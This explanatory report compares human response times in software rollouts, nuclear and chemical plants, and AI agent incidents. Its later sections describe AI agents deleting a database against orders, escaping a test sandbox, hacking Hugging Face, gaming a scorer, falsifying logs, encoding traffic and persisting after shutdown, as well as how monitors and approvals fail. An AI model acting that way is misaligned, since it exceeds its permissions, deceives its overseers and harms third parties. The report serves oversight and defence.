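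The company could shorten the first stage instead of abandoning it. A ten-minute wait would allow 165 extra break-ins. Even if each break-in were 100 times as harmful as a crash, staging would prevent more harm than it caused when more than one update in 600 was faulty. It would catch only faults that appear within ten minutes, but Cloudflare's alerts in December arrived after three minutes. If malware were copying itself from machine to machine, though, infections might double every few minutes, and even a short delay could do too much harm.

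Little about these outages suggests that the changes had to reach everyone at once. CrowdStrike's update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. In December, Cloudflare was already rolling out its urgent protection against the React flaw in stages, and the outage happened because it switched off an internal tool that did not affect customers. Cloudflare conceded in its plan that changing the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

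Staged releases can also be fairly quick. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that its release process for one major system, which starts with customers on the free service, had run more than 50 times in seven days. It said that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback, and that this work would have prevented both outages. This is the company's own judgement about two faults it already understands, so it is weaker evidence about future faults.

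### Faults that a staged rollout misses

A waiting period reveals only faults that occur during it. Google's new quota check ran in every region for two weeks before a policy change triggered the crash, and CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed on customers' computers for almost five months. A longer wait would not have helped much in either case. Both companies needed to release the data that triggered the fault in stages, as well as the faulty code. Google has since promised to spread such data gradually and allow enough time to detect problems.

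The first machines to receive an update may also differ from the rest. A company that starts with its own staff's computers won't see a fault that affects only hospital equipment. Rare faults are hard to detect even in a representative group. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 50,000, while one in 1,000 crashes in any hour for other reasons. If the first stage covers 100,000 machines, the update crashes two of them, and about 100 others crash in the same hour. Engineers could not reliably detect the two extra crashes by counting, although the update would crash 200 machines in a full release to 10 million.

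Health checks can also miss a failure because they monitor the wrong system. Cloudflare changed its database permissions gradually in November, but the resulting file reached every part of another system at once, and the damage appeared there. A check on the database alone would have found nothing wrong, and the gradual change made the symptoms harder to interpret.

Some faults appear only at full scale. For example, if requests expire after ten minutes, a lease manager that can handle 100 a minute can clear a queue of 1,000 in time. But if 5,000 arrive together, most will expire and return to the queue, and the manager may never catch up. A trial with 50 machines would not reveal the problem. AWS is now building tests of how its own lease manager recovers at large scale.

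The conflict between the Enactors also required an unlikely sequence of delays that a small trial would probably not have produced. Engineers can search for such sequences with formal modelling, in which a computer explores the possible orders of events in a simplified description of the system. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team included formal modelling among the lessons of the outage in a conference talk, summarized in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

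Since some faults will get past every stage, companies also try to keep the parts of their networks separate. A Google Cloud outage on 20 August 2026 disrupted many services in the us-west1 region for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2026), whereas the June 2025 crash hit every region. Separation also helps with repairs if engineers can reach their tools while the main network is down. Cloudflare has built backup access to 18 important internal services, and in April 2026 more than 200 of its staff practised using it.

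## How nuclear and chemical plants decide that a person is too slow

Designers of nuclear and chemical plants have to work out before a plant runs whether its operators could respond to a fault in time, because an explosion can't be undone. For each fault they can foresee, they compare the time operators would need with the time available, and they automate the response if people would be too slow. Software companies often learn how long their engineers take to stop an outage only when one happens.

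### Britain's 30-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to keep a nuclear plant safe for about 30 minutes without operator help. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, applies this expectation to the faults that a plant's designers must plan for. The systems also need enough capacity. For example, a cooling system must have enough water to last through the early part of the accident without anyone starting another supply.

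ONR bases its 30-minute rule on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and do not yet understand the situation. The rule guards against late actions and also against hasty ones, which can do more harm. ONR did not derive the figure from measurements of how fast operators work, which would differ for every fault and plant.

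The 30 minutes start when the operators receive a signal that the plant needs protection. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also uses 30 minutes for reactors but counts from when the fault occurs, so operators have less time if the alarm comes late.

In an invented example, an alarm sounds one minute after a fault. The operators are ready to act 18 minutes later, and the action takes six minutes.

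| Time since the fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | The alarm sounds |
| 19 minutes | The operators have found the cause and planned a response |
| 31 minutes | The designer may assume that they start to act |
| 37 minutes | The designer may assume that they have finished |

The designer must automate a safety system that has to start by minute 35 to save the plant, even though real operators would probably have finished by minute 25. The 12 minutes between readiness and permitted action allow for error in the estimate. If the operators needed 40 minutes to get ready, the designer would have to use that figure. For work outside the control room, the designer adds the time to pass on the instruction and walk to the equipment.

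The rule limits what designers may rely on, but operators can still act during the first half hour. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

### Exceptions to the rule

ONR accepts that 30 minutes can be too cautious for simpler plants and tasks. It gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls, faces few possible faults and can make any of them safe by stopping the crane. Disconnecting SMARS could have been a similar standard response at Knight Capital.

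The owner of an existing plant may also rely on faster action by operators if automation is not reasonably practicable. The owner must then show that the alarm is unmistakable, the action is simple, the operators train for it regularly and there is time to spare.

The rule does not cover severe accidents, which go beyond the faults the plant was designed to withstand. Operators may then have to act early because no automatic system can cope. ONR tells its inspectors to treat claims about such actions with considerable caution, since the operators will have practised only in emergency exercises and perhaps on simulators with limited models of these accidents.

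### The American standard

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) addressed the same problem in a standard called ANSI/ANS-58.8. An early draft set a minimum time for each class of fault. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, describe how it worked. After the first alarm, designers had to allow 5 minutes for fairly common faults, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the rarest and most severe. They then added at least 45 seconds for each control the operator had to use, including the time to check that it had worked:

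minimum time = time for diagnosis + 45 seconds × number of controls

An operator who had to use four controls to handle an infrequent fault would therefore need at least 10 + 3 = 13 minutes. If the operator had 14 minutes between the alarm and the last useful moment to act, the designer could leave the job to the operator. With six controls, the minimum rose to 14.5 minutes, so the designer had to automate the job.

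Beare and colleagues tested these times on 24 crews from three power companies. Each crew dealt with up to ten faults in a full-size control room simulator. The table gives six of them.

| Fault | Time allowed for diagnosis | Time by which 95 per cent of crews would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine shuts down | 5 min | 54 s |
| Condenser tube leaks | 5 min | 5 min 22 s |
| Condenser loses its vacuum | 5 min | 6 min 27 s |
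| Outside power fails | 10 min | 55 s |
| Steam relief valve fails | 10 min | 5 min 50 s |
| Fuel is damaged | 20 min | 22 s |

The crews were quick when the alarm was clear and the response simple, and slow when they had to work out what was wrong. To find a faulty relief valve, for example, someone had to leave the main controls and read a recorder on a back panel. Contrary to the draft's assumption, the crews did not take longer over more severe faults.

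The experiment included only one fault of the most severe class, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real accident. The times also measure only how long crews took to make the first correct action, not whether they completed the response, and crews left out more than 5 per cent of the required actions.

ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) still required a design to pass time tests before its safety analysis could rely on operators. A working group later checked the tests against newer industry data, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), again set minimum intervals, one for diagnosis and another for the operator's action.

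The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for identifying manual actions that have a time limit, calculating and validating the time they require, and tracking it afterwards, rather than setting a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum is easy to apply before a plant exists, but it may be wrong for a particular control room. A calculated time fits the plant better, as long as someone checks it with real crews and rechecks it when equipment or staffing changes.

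The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring plants to automate more of their operators' tasks. In a rough 1982 estimate of the benefit, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 attempts, and that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later. The changes would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants, but the estimated value for money could have been wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, better emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern.

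### Process safety time and the operator's credit

Chemical engineers call the available time the process safety time. The international standard for automatic safety systems in this industry, IEC 61511, measures it from the failure to the hazardous event, assuming that the safety system does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start from the alarm, because an operator cannot respond before it sounds:

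process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) / rate of change

The alarm on one compressor sounds when the gas leaving it reaches 80 °C, and the design limit is 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 2 °C a minute, the operator would have 20 minutes to respond. Real rates vary as a fault develops, so Akintoye and Harrow also simulated the plant, which makes an ingredient of polyester. For the three faults they describe, operators had well under the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for a safety alarm. They concluded that operators could not serve as an effective layer of protection against any of these faults.

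Plants use several layers of protection. The ordinary control system keeps the process within its normal range. If it fails, an alarm alerts the operator, and if the operator fails, an automatic trip stops the process. Engineers estimate how much each layer reduces the risk and multiply the reductions.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at chemical plants, gives little credit in risk calculations to alarms that need a human response. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a company to claim that an ordinary safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, which means the operator may fail to prevent one accident in ten. A company that claims more has to meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems, with the operator as one component.

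Operators need practice even to reduce risk by a factor of ten, which means failing no more than 10 per cent of the time. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, calculates in one example that an operator who practises a response twice a year will fail about 8 per cent of the time. Bridges, who runs a process safety consultancy, says a site may need to test every operator on every such alarm once a year. A plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms would need 2,600 tests a year.

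The credit also does not apply if the operator caused the fault. Someone who opened the wrong valve because they were tired or had been given a bad instruction may still be tired or misinformed when the alarm sounds.

### A worked example: an overfilling tank

Suppose a fuel tank has a cross-section of 500 square metres, and its alarm sounds when the fuel is one metre below the rim. The tank then has room for another 500 cubic metres. If fuel flows in at 500 cubic metres an hour, the tank overflows 60 minutes after the alarm.

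The operator takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 10 to confirm it and find the cause, 8 to walk to the inlet valve and 5 to close it by hand, for a total of 25 minutes. Bridges usually wants the time allowed for the response to be at most half the process safety time, to leave room for error.

| Flow into the tank | Alarm to overflow | Margin after the operator's 25 minutes | Can the plant rely on the operator? |
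|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m³/h | 60 min | 35 min | Yes |
| 600 m³/h | 50 min | 25 min | Just |
| 1,000 m³/h | 30 min | 5 min | No, the margin is too small |
| 1,500 m³/h | 20 min | −5 min | No, the tank overflows first |

Under Bridges's rule, the tank needs an automatic trip once the flow exceeds 600 cubic metres an hour. An average operator would still act in time at flows of up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, but at that rate any delay would cause a spill.

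The owner has other ways to gain time. If the operator could close the valve from the control room in one minute, the response would take 13 minutes and the limit would rise to about 1,150 cubic metres an hour. The owner could also set the alarm lower, but at 1,500 cubic metres an hour it would have to sound 2.5 metres below the rim, which would leave another 750 cubic metres of the tank unused in normal operation.

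A slow-filling tank may also need a trip, because an operator with plenty of time can still fail. If the filling controls fail once every ten years and the operator misses one case in ten, the tank overflows about once a century. That may be tolerable for a tank of water but not for a tank of petrol next to a town. A trip that fails once in 100 attempts would reduce that to once in 10,000 years.

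### What a trip needs

That figure holds only if the alarm and the trip fail independently. If both used the same level sensor, and it failed in one case out of 200, each sensor failure would disable both the alarm and the trip. With their overall failure rates unchanged, the tank would overflow about once in 1,800 years, more than five times as often. A trip therefore needs its own sensor, logic and valve, separate from the control system whose failure it has to correct.

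Separate equipment can fail too. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a faulty level sensor kept the alarm from sounding as a tank filled. Akintoye and Harrow write that an independent switch should then have shut off the flow but did not. The tank overflowed and the depot exploded.

Regular tests can reveal such a failure before an emergency does, and they should measure how fast the trip works. Valves stick and sensors get dirty, so a trip can slow down for years and still pass a test that checks only whether the valve closes. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) examines the common rule that a trip should take no more than half the process safety time. If a trip starts at that limit and slows by 7 per cent a year, compounded, its response time roughly doubles in ten years and uses up the whole margin.

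In the example, a trip sensor 20 centimetres below the rim leaves room for 100 cubic metres, which would fill in four minutes at the highest flow. Under the half-time rule, a new trip should close the valve within two minutes.

Simple equipment is easier to test and has fewer parts that can slow down. Dearden expects little slowing in a level sensor that cuts the power to a pump, so it needs a smaller margin than a temperature probe and a powered valve in a liquid that leaves deposits.

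The designer must also define the safe state. For the tank it is a closed inlet, so the valve should close by itself if it loses power or its signal.

### When a sudden stop is dangerous

Many processes have no single switch that makes them safe. Akintoye and Harrow started each of their three simulated faults by closing a valve. Closing the one at the top of a distillation column trapped the vapour, and the pressure rose. A trip that closed every valve in the plant at once could therefore cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Even when a long pipeline is filling a tank, suddenly closing the inlet valve can send a damaging pressure surge back through the pipe, so the pump may have to stop first or the valve may have to close slowly.

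Designers set the order of the steps in an automatic shutdown, or trip. In a vessel where chemicals release heat as they react, a trip typically cuts off the feed but leaves the cooling and stirring on, because stopping all three together would trap the heat inside.

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the full-power level. One of the faults Beare and colleagues simulated was a loss of cooling in a reactor already at zero power. The crews had to restore the cooling, but not immediately, because the remaining heat was low enough to allow a delay.

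Some later steps also have deadlines. In some reactors, when a large pipe breaks, pumps first inject water from a storage tank and must then switch to recirculating the water that has collected in the building. The NRC noted that operators at some plants made this switch by hand and had to finish before the tank ran dry. Larger breaks left them less time. Automating the first step gives people time to prepare for the second, but only if they know the deadline is approaching.

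### False trips and the case for human judgement

A trip can also stop a plant when nothing is wrong. The owner loses production, and shutting down and restarting carry risks. Suppose the tank's trip causes one false stop every five years, each costing £300,000, for an average of £60,000 a year. If an overflow would cost £50 million, reducing its frequency from once a century to once in 10,000 years saves £495,000 a year, more than the false stops cost. If an overflow would cost only £5 million and endanger nobody, the trip is not worth having, because it saves £49,500 a year, less than the false stops cost.

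Adding sensors can reduce false trips, but it sometimes makes the plant less safe. Suppose each sensor, independently of the others, has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real overfill and a 1 per cent chance each month of falsely reporting one.

| Arrangement | Misses a real overfill | False trip in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
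| Two sensors, both must agree | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Three sensors improve both figures, but they cost more and need more maintenance.

Bridges argues that companies undervalue operators because "humans are human" and make mistakes, even though instruments also fail. An operator can compare an alarm with other readings, recognise that it is false and prevent a needless shutdown. Bridges's troubleshooting guides therefore include a step for deciding whether an alarm is real.

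This freedom is dangerous if it includes switching off the protection. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, because they misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water. Part of the core melted. ONR's ban on cancelling a correct safety action addresses this kind of mistake, but the operators believed the action was incorrect.

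Setting the alarm well before the trip gives the operator time to judge the situation, but safety doesn't depend on that judgement. At the lowest flow, the tank's operator has 48 minutes between the alarm and the trip, enough to check a second gauge and dismiss a false alarm. At the highest flow, only four minutes remain once the fuel reaches the trip sensor, less than half the time allowed for diagnosis. The trip should then close the valve at once, and the operator can check afterwards whether it was necessary.

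## AI agents: how long harmful actions ran before anyone stopped them

People who supervise an AI agent seldom know how long they have to stop a harmful action. An engineer can use a tank's fill rate to calculate how long an operator has to stop it from overflowing, but an agent chooses its own steps. It may spend an hour reading files and then delete a database in seconds.

In recent incidents, some AI agents finished harmful actions before anyone could interrupt them, while others continued for days or weeks because people did not notice or understand what the agents were doing.

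### Harm done within seconds or minutes

The coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups took roughly nine seconds. Most drivers can take over from an automated car in less time, but they know what a takeover request means. Someone watching a coding agent would have to read the command, realise that it applied to live data and not a test copy, and find a way to cancel it. Closing the agent's window would not cancel a command already sent to another company's servers, so the time to intervene may end when the agent sends the command, well before the data is gone.

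In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. According to the agent's reply, a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Nobody interrupted the deletion, but it did little lasting harm because an earlier version of the database still existed.

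Attackers' agents can steal data just as quickly. The security blog ZeroHunt describes an attack, documented by the security company Sysdig, in which an agent used eight simultaneous connections to copy a table of credentials from a database in 113 seconds. The copying was over before a typical monitoring system would have finished sorting the first alert. But 48 minutes had passed between the agent obtaining cloud credentials and first using them, and a defender who had noticed the theft could have cancelled the credentials in that time.

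An agent's quick action can cause harm that lasts much longer. In March 2026 an employee at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum, and the agent posted advice there without approval. As a result, unauthorised employees could see sensitive data for nearly two hours, according to gentic.news' *Meta's Internal AI Agent Triggered Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). The article is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of a social media report. If the two-hour figure is right, someone who ended the exposure after ten minutes would have shortened it by more than 90 per cent.

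### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much longer incident took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report that August, OpenAI described how agents escaped this environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

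Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

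Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, according to OpenAI. The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they treated Hugging Face as a possible source of clues.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
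|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | The agents' traffic overloads the shared service, and OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it and rebuilds it |
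| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
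| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy from the same family of models |

The agents were active on Hugging Face's servers for about 46 hours after their first command. About nine days after that command, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

### Why Hugging Face needed two days

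The agents' speed does not fully explain the delay. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that the company counted 7,677 on the busiest day, 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Nobody could have reviewed each action at that pace, but the agents were far slower than Knight Capital's faulty program. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. A person who had understood the first signs could have disconnected the affected machines in that time.

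Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals, but noze explains that the company did not raise the priority of the alerts as it should have, so nobody connected them while the attack was growing. It was also a weekend. The agents mostly explored the systems without breaking them, so people had few obvious symptoms to notice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously.

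An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected the signals. Staff then used other AI agents to analyse the logs in hours rather than the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They lost some time because commercial AI models refused to process the attack data. The models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers.

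If only 13 hours are available, AI could leave time to act by cutting a full analysis from, say, two days by hand to four hours. But Hugging Face could also have isolated suspicious servers before it understood the whole attack, just as Knight could have disconnected its order router before finding the fault. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone on staff within minutes on any day of the week.

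It is unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face itself stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that at about 01:30 on 12 July, less than ten hours after the first command, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously. By early that day, all 11 agents they identified as the most important coordinators were no longer active. They suspect that an external process ended these runs but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

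The lockout was still useful. After the coordinators had gone, the remaining agents copied some of Hugging Face's private source code, and on 13 July they proposed a change to a private code repository. That change never became part of the company's software, and a later review found no unauthorised changes to the software it had published. If the agents had kept their access for another week, they might have made such changes, although they were already pursuing the attack less.

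### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI received three alerts before it understood what its agents were doing. The evidence about its response comes from the company itself, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine that response.

On 27 June, on-call staff correctly traced the first alert to a test in which agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff could have stopped this activity, but they advised that stopping the test was not required.

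Their decision is easier to understand because the test was meant to find out whether agents could break into software, so signs of hacking may have looked normal. An automatic rule that stopped every cyber test at the first sign of an attack would constantly stop tests that were working as intended. Still, ending the test would have done OpenAI little harm compared with letting an agent escape. OpenAI had no paying customers on this system, and it paused its tests a week later anyway.

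The second alert came because the agents had overloaded the shared service, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI might not have discovered for some time that the agents controlled the service if they had used it less heavily. Staff took the service offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system with stricter limits.

This human override affected the service but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a software flaw, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how important the messages between agents were. It had also trained one of its models during the weeks the first message board was in use, and rebuilding the service erased the messages but not what that model had learned. The earliest runs in the data that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again roughly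 three hours later.

The third alert, on 19 July, concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took control of one of the machines that ran the shared service. One agent completed its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the tests.

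OpenAI still did not know it was connected to the attack on Hugging Face. It had contacted the company on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled some because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the case.

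Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. All three alerts came on a weekend, when companies usually have fewer people on duty, but it is unclear whether this slowed the response.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI took much stronger action on 5 July and the agents still found another way out within days. An earlier stop could have helped if it had led someone to ask why the agents were communicating. If OpenAI had closed one gap and restarted the test, it would probably have gained only a little time.

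### More activity than people could read

OpenAI's tests that July involved at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. After the attack, the company used AI to search for similar behaviour in the records of millions of earlier runs, more than any team could read.

But people could have read the message board. The agents posted about ten messages a minute on average over five days. At ten seconds a message, one person could read six a minute, so two people working without a break could just have kept up, except at the busiest times. Reading all 70,000 messages would have taken one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The messages were abbreviated and hard to follow, but a reader would not have needed many to see that isolated agents were working together. The main difficulty was that the people who could have ordered a stop did not know about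 the messages.

People can also check a random sample. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and its staff read the records of 100, chosen at random. The chance of finding misconduct depends on how far it has spread:

| Agents involved | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 per cent |
| 50 | 15 per cent |
| 1,200 | 98 per cent |

A sample taken a few hours after the board's first message, when it had more than 50 agents, would probably have missed it. A sample taken a few days later would almost certainly have included a participant. Sampling can therefore help detect activity that lasts for weeks, but it is a poor way to catch it early. It is also slow when records are as long as these were. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth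 of computing in six days.

The records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of those they examined. The falsifications they saw were obvious, small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors use. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but a person who relied on a falsified record would still be misled.

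At Hugging Face, the agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually found. The evidence was in the logs throughout the attack, but staff could not read it until they worked out the encoding.

### What continued after the agents stopped

An agent's actions can continue to have effects after its run ends. Some agents set up small programs that sent information to the message board after their runs were over. On 19 July, nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents based on a different model found files the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service.

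Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The company then rebuilt the affected servers. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it later found a copy it had missed. It shut that copy down on 29 July, almost ten days after it had begun to stop the tests. The copy was little used and may have been harmless.

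Some of the harm is permanent. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not be sure of recalling every copy of its private code and data, some of which the agents had posted publicly online.

### How often anyone stops harmful AI

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied some 1,400 incidents of harm caused by AI. He had two language models from different companies classify each incident independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them, or about 970.

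Including the incidents he left out could not reverse the finding. The share of the 1,400 in which nobody stopped the harm would fall to about 69 per cent if somebody had stopped it in every excluded case, and rise to about 83 per cent if nobody had stopped it in any.

Using two models to classify incidents guards against random mistakes. If each model misclassified one incident in ten and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one in a hundred. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may misread a vague news report in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two well-informed investigators.

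The models also depend on what people knew when they described an incident. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack described a single AI system that had strayed from its task. Perez notes that the August reports instead described some 1,200 cooperating agents. Someone who classified the case in July could easily have reached a different view of whether and how anyone could have stopped it.

The 80 per cent figure is not the share of incidents in which people were too slow, because it includes many kinds of AI harm, some of which were over as soon as they happened. Incidents that somebody stopped early may also never become public, which would make stops look rarer than they are. Harmful activity that nobody has discovered is missing too, which makes stops look more common than they are.

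Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, Perez found that people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop harms to information, the economy or society, and mostly lacked the technical means to stop physical harms and AI agents. The nine-second deletion fits this pattern, since probably no one could have interrupted it without a safeguard already in place.

It fits OpenAI's decision of 27 June less well. The on-call staff had found the test that caused the alert, and OpenAI could have ended it. They lacked both a correct understanding of what the agents were doing and a rule requiring them to stop the test even without that understanding. Speed is also only part of the problem in Wang and colleagues' collection of agent incidents, where unnoticed errors outnumbered visible actions that nobody had a real chance to stop. A deleted database is much harder to overlook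 than agents exchanging messages, so the true share of unnoticed failures may be even higher.

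## Automatic limits and stops for AI agents

The owner of an AI agent can limit its permissions before it starts, have software pause it while it runs, and prepare to undo its actions afterwards. Some of these measures need a person for every action, while others take almost no human time after setup.

| Measure | When it works | Human time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Before an action | Setting them up and keeping them current | The agent can misuse what it is allowed to use |
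| Spending and rate caps | Before an action | Choosing the limits | One permitted action can do great damage |
| Human approval | Before an action | Seconds to minutes per request | People approve without reading |
| Automatic monitor | As the agent tries to act | Only the alarms that reach a person | It misses some harm and blocks some harmless work |
| Limits on number and lifetime | While agents run | Choosing the limits | Harm can happen within the limits |
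| Recursive shutdown | While agents run | One decision | It misses agents that do not get the signal |
| Rollback and isolation | After the harm | Minutes to days | Nobody can recall what has left the system |

### Permissions and caps

Permissions determine which files, tools and accounts an agent can use. They work without anyone watching, because an agent that has no access to backups cannot delete them, however fast it acts. But somebody has to keep the permissions up to date, and the agent's software has to check them at the right moment.

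In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. The company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend that the software check the agent's authority again before every important action. They also recommend that an agent that delegates a task pass on only the permissions the task requires.

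Even correct permissions cannot ensure that an agent does only what the user wanted. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked. People also loosen permissions to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands.

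A cap limits how much damage an agent can do before anyone responds. If an agent may make at most 20 payments an hour of up to $50 each, it can lose no more than $1,000 an hour, or $3,000 if people need three hours to stop it. The cap has to cover all of a company's agents together, since 100 agents with the same individual cap could lose $100,000 an hour.

Rate caps do little against a single destructive command, such as one that deletes a database. They can also stop useful work. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent makes as many calls as its own task can use, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls, including those that needed only a few calls.

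### Human approval and approval fatigue

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that connect an AI model to its tools, and found that four wait indefinitely for a person's approval. It recommends that a harness never answer an approval request by itself. It also recommends that the harness show its own warning before the agent's explanation, because an agent may describe a dangerous command in reassuring words.

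According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Although they may reject many of these plans because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous, they clearly give more thought to plans than to these requests.

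Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic monitor, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

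Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Those who completed 50 requests may also have differed from those who did not. Still, the results suggest that a tired reviewer adds little to a good monitor. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

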